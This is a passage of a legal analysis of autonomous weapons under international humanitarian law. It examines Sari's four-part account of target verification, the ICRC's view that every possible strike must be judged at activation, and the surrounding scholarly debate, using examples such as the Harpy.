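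The duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target does not require an attacker to guarantee that the target is lawful. According to Sari, the governments that negotiated the treaty rejected wording that would have required attackers to ensure their targets were military, because Britain and others thought this unrealistic. An attacker who checks properly and still hits the wrong thing has not necessarily broken the rule. Governments also differ over how sure an attacker must be. Norway's military manual requires that a target be more likely than not to be lawful, France's and Spain's require reasonable certainty, and Britain's gives a target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial.

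The British manual places the duty to verify a target on anyone with discretion over the attack, from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. With a Harpy, the duty would fall mainly on whoever sets the search area and time limit, and hardly at all on a soldier who launches the weapon under orders.

Article 57(3) uses the word "selected" in the rule on choosing between military objectives that offer a similar advantage. Here, selecting means picking one of several objects that somebody has already found to be lawful targets. A commander who has only described a class has selected nothing in this sense, because there are no known objects to choose between. That does not settle what the word means in a definition of autonomous weapons, but it affects who or what can compare the danger to civilians. A pilot with photographs of two bridges can work out which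 attack would endanger fewer civilians. If a weapon finds two radars and ranks them itself, only the weapon can make that comparison, and it may have no information about civilians.

### Verification in four parts

Sari divides the duty to verify into four parts:

- gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings;
- assessing how reliable that information is;
- legal characterisation, which means deciding whether the target is a military objective that the attacker may hit;
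- individuation, which here means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the other three steps were about.

The treaty expressly mentions only legal characterisation, but verifying anything would be hard without the other three. Good evidence about one lorry doesn't help if the missile hits another. Some manuals also spell out the earlier steps. Denmark's manual calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of each other, and the first precaution listed in the US manual is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information.

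Sari then argues that the duty applies to the particular object, not its class. An attacker can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the vehicle in front of a sensor is one. The treaty requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and a 1958 ICRC draft already required that targets be "duly identified" as well as belonging to a recognised military category. Under Norway's manual, attackers planning to target a person should locate "the right person", and under the US manual, they should confirm that the person or object is the intended target.

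Sari also relies on four judgments:

- In *Strugar* (2005), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. The judges looked for credible intelligence that enemy forces were there and found none.
- In the *Targeted Killings* case (2006), Israel's Supreme Court required thoroughly verified information about the identity and activity of a civilian said to be taking part in hostilities.
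- In *Dragomir Milošević* (2009), the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges refused to treat attacks as lawful because of the kind of zone in which they took place. They wanted an assessment case by case.
- In *Karadžić* (2019), appeal judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the object in question was contributing to military action.

None of these cases involved a weapon that searches for its own targets. They show that a court will ask about the particular object hit, and *Milošević* is a clear warning against reasoning from the character of an area. But they don't establish that an attacker must have had that object in mind. An attacker might instead have good evidence about everything the weapon could hit.

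The table applies the four parts to a radar that scouts have found and to a Harpy's search for any enemy radar.

| Part of verification | One radar that scouts have found | Any enemy radar in a search area |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People, from the scouts and other intelligence | People study the area, and the weapon detects the signal |
| Assessing reliability | People compare the sources | People decide how close a match must be, and the weapon measures it |
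| Legal characterisation | People judge this radar | People judge enemy radars as a class |
| Individuation | People confirm which radar to attack | The weapon does this when it commits to one signal |

Sari's argument implies that people have not finished verifying the target when they activate the Harpy, and that the weapon does the rest of the verification. The weapon does even more of it in the hypothetical search modelled on the SPICE-250, where the bomb has to recognise vehicles by their appearance and track one until it strikes.

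Choosing a category differs less from naming a target than the table suggests. A missile that locks on after launch also has to find the right ship, so its seeker helps determine whether it hits the ship the crew had evidence about. A named target can also stop being lawful. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation using it has moved elsewhere. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a target on an approved list does not complete the duty to verify it. So an officer may have selected a building without adequately verifying it.

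### The ICRC's answer: judge every possible strike in advance

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives much the same description of the weapon. After activation, it strikes whatever fits a general target profile, so its users do not choose the particular target and probably will not know what it is. The ICRC therefore agrees with Sari that choosing a class is not choosing the target, but disagrees about what people can and must decide beforehand.

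In the ICRC's view, people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, and cannot delegate this to a machine. Machines may perform technical tasks, but a person has to judge whether these are done well enough for the attack to comply with the law. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the person must make these judgments beforehand.

Whether choosing a category satisfies the duty to verify a target depends partly on when an attack begins. The ICRC treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that began when a person activated the weapon. It compares this with a landmine treaty, several of whose rules apply from the moment someone lays a mine. At activation, users must satisfy themselves that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. They must also allow for changes they could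 reasonably foresee.

Nobody could do this for a weapon that might attack any vehicle in a city for a week. The ICRC therefore wants strict limits on where autonomous weapons operate, for how long and how many times they may strike. It would allow them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. People would supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off as far as feasible. Where that is not feasible, the weapons would need a way to destroy or disable themselves. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and weapons that target people.

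Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature makes it easier to judge a whole class in advance, because such objects are less likely to change status between activation and strike. A tank will usually still be a military objective two hours later, whereas a bus that was carrying soldiers may have dropped them off and picked up a family. The limit doesn't account for every change, since a tank's crew may have surrendered before the strike.

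The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) asks governments to restore this limit, which earlier versions of the Chair's text contained. The paper also supports the draft's requirement of human judgement and control. It does not discuss Sari's argument, which appeared the same month.

The United States took a different view in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019). It agreed that the law imposes duties on combatants, not machines, but thought that activating a weapon might not by itself be an attack. It also thought that a commander could lawfully use a weapon to strike targets the commander did not know of at activation. For example, a system that protects a vehicle may shoot down a rocket fired after the crew switched the system on. In its view, the commander must intend to hit military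 objectives, have good reason to rely on the system, and judge that the risk to civilians from activating it is not excessive.

An overall judgment of risk could permit an attack that the ICRC's approach would not. Suppose an enemy radar might be at any of 20 sites, all equally likely. An attack would harm no civilians at 19 of them, but would kill about ten at the last, which is beside a clinic. The expected number of civilian deaths is about 0.5. A commander who considered only this average might launch the weapon. Under the ICRC's approach, the commander would also have to ask whether the strike beside the clinic would be lawful, and exclude that site if it would not. The ICRC's approach seems better, because the average can be low even when a strike at one of the sites would be indefensible.

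### Sari's three objections

In the Lieber Institute article, Sari first objects that technical tasks and legal judgments are not as separate as the ICRC assumes. A weapon that compares a signal with its library is gathering information and assessing its reliability, and the legal duty includes both.

This describes the work fairly, but it is compatible with the ICRC's position, which lets machines carry out such tasks if a person has judged the machines adequate for the attack. Sari accepts that the duty always rests with people and asks whether the machine performs its share well enough to meet it. For a weapon like the Harpy, the two views may lead to much the same precautions. They differ more over a weapon that has to determine whether a bus is currently carrying soldiers. The ICRC would not allow this, whereas Sari would if the weapon could do it reliably enough.

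The second objection is that there is not yet a particular object to verify when a person activates the weapon. Sari concludes that people cannot finish verifying at that point, however careful they are. If the law reserved every part of verification to people, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, but the ICRC does not believe that all such weapons are unlawful.

A person can, however, verify something about an object without knowing which object it is. Suppose a system on a tank shoots only at small objects that approach at the speed of a rocket, and nothing civilian in the area behaves like that. The crew can be confident in advance that whatever sets it off will be a lawful target. The system must still measure each object's speed, but the crew has already made the legal judgment that matters. So Sari is right that some work remains after activation, but that work doesn't always include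 a legal judgment.

This answer works only if the features in the target profile reliably indicate that an object is a military objective. Speed may be a reliable indicator for a rocket, but a vehicle's shape is much weaker evidence, as Sari's ice-cream van illustrates. So a person who approves "rocket launchers" as a class leaves a difficult part of the verification to the software.

Third, Sari argues that the ICRC contradicts itself. In its position paper, the ICRC warns against classifying objects as military objectives in advance and insists that attackers keep gathering information during an attack as far as feasible. But if the attack begins when the weapon is activated, and the weapon selects its own targets, only the machine can gather that information.

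The first half of this objection omits an exception. The ICRC accepts classification in advance "to some extent" for objects that are military by nature, the only targets against which it would allow autonomous weapons. The second half is more persuasive. A human supervisor could gather some of the information, but the ICRC would also permit some weapons that nobody can supervise, provided they can destroy or disable themselves. With those weapons, only the machine's own sensors can detect that something has changed, if they are able to.

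Lawyers Sari cites are divided. In 2016 Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, argued that a machine may not attack a military objective unless people apply legal judgment to an attack on that specific objective at that time. Moyes agrees with Sari that the particular object matters, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti consider autonomous weapons unlawful because such weapons cannot exercise the discretion the law requires.

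Marco Sassòli, on the other hand, thinks that planners may be far from the attack in time and place, as long as they define the parameters and make sure the weapon has the information it needs to apply them. His view is probably the best legal support for letting people choose only a class. The information condition is hard to meet, however. A Harpy can detect a hostile radar signal, for example, but lacks the information to apply a parameter such as "no clinic nearby".

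### What changes if people ask who does which task

Sari argues more broadly that people and machines share both selection and verification, so one should ask which tasks each performs. This explains why two people can agree on every fact about a Harpy and still disagree about who selected the radar. One is thinking of the officers who chose the class, the library and the area, and the other is thinking of the weapon that picked out one transmitter.

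The approach is also useful to designers. Some precautions depend on what surrounds the target, and Sari identifies three ways to handle them after activation. The weapon can send its information to a person, who then decides. It can make the assessment itself, though most experts doubt that current systems can weigh civilian harm against military advantage. It can also break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This last option would not work for a Harpy, which senses only radar signals, so somebody has to reduce the risk in advance by limiting its search area, much as the ICRC proposes.

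The tasks also depend on each other. Suppose software recognises 95% of rocket launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers. In an area with 10 launchers and 990 other vehicles, it would correctly identify 9.5 launchers on average and wrongly flag 9.9 other vehicles. About 49% of its matches would be right, just short of Norway's standard that a target be more likely than not lawful. In an area with 10 launchers and 90 other vehicles, about 91% of its matches would be right.

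The software is identical in both areas, so a commander who chooses the first makes verification worse without changing the weapon, the class or the confidence threshold. Sari argues that a machine can comply with the rules on doubt by holding fire when its confidence is too low. That is right in principle, but a confidence score means little unless somebody has tested it in conditions like those of the attack.

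Sari argues that if people could feasibly verify a target themselves, and do so more reliably than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal. The ICRC similarly argues that attackers may have to choose another weapon if it would let a person intervene and reduce harm to civilians. But Sari would allow a machine to perform all four parts if it were good enough and human involvement would sacrifice too much military advantage. One can accept the four-part analysis without going that far, and let a weapon individuate its targets while still wanting people to decide what counts as a military objective.

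A yes-or-no line is still needed after asking which tasks humans performed, because the Pentagon's senior review and any future treaty will either apply to a weapon or not. A long list of human tasks could also mislead. A government might point out that people wrote the software, chose the class of target, drew the search area, set the threshold and trained the crew. All of this could be true of a weapon that attacked a lorry nobody had seen.

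Sari accepts the need for a line and wants to keep the exclusion in the Geneva text for cases where people determine the specific target. He thinks this exclusion draws the line exactly where the analysis of verification would. That is true for a single named target but may not be for a group. Norway and the Chair read the exclusion as covering a weapon sent against a chosen convoy even if nobody has checked the vehicle it hits. If checking each vehicle was feasible, the attackers would have failed in their duty under Article 57, even though a human had selected the convoy.
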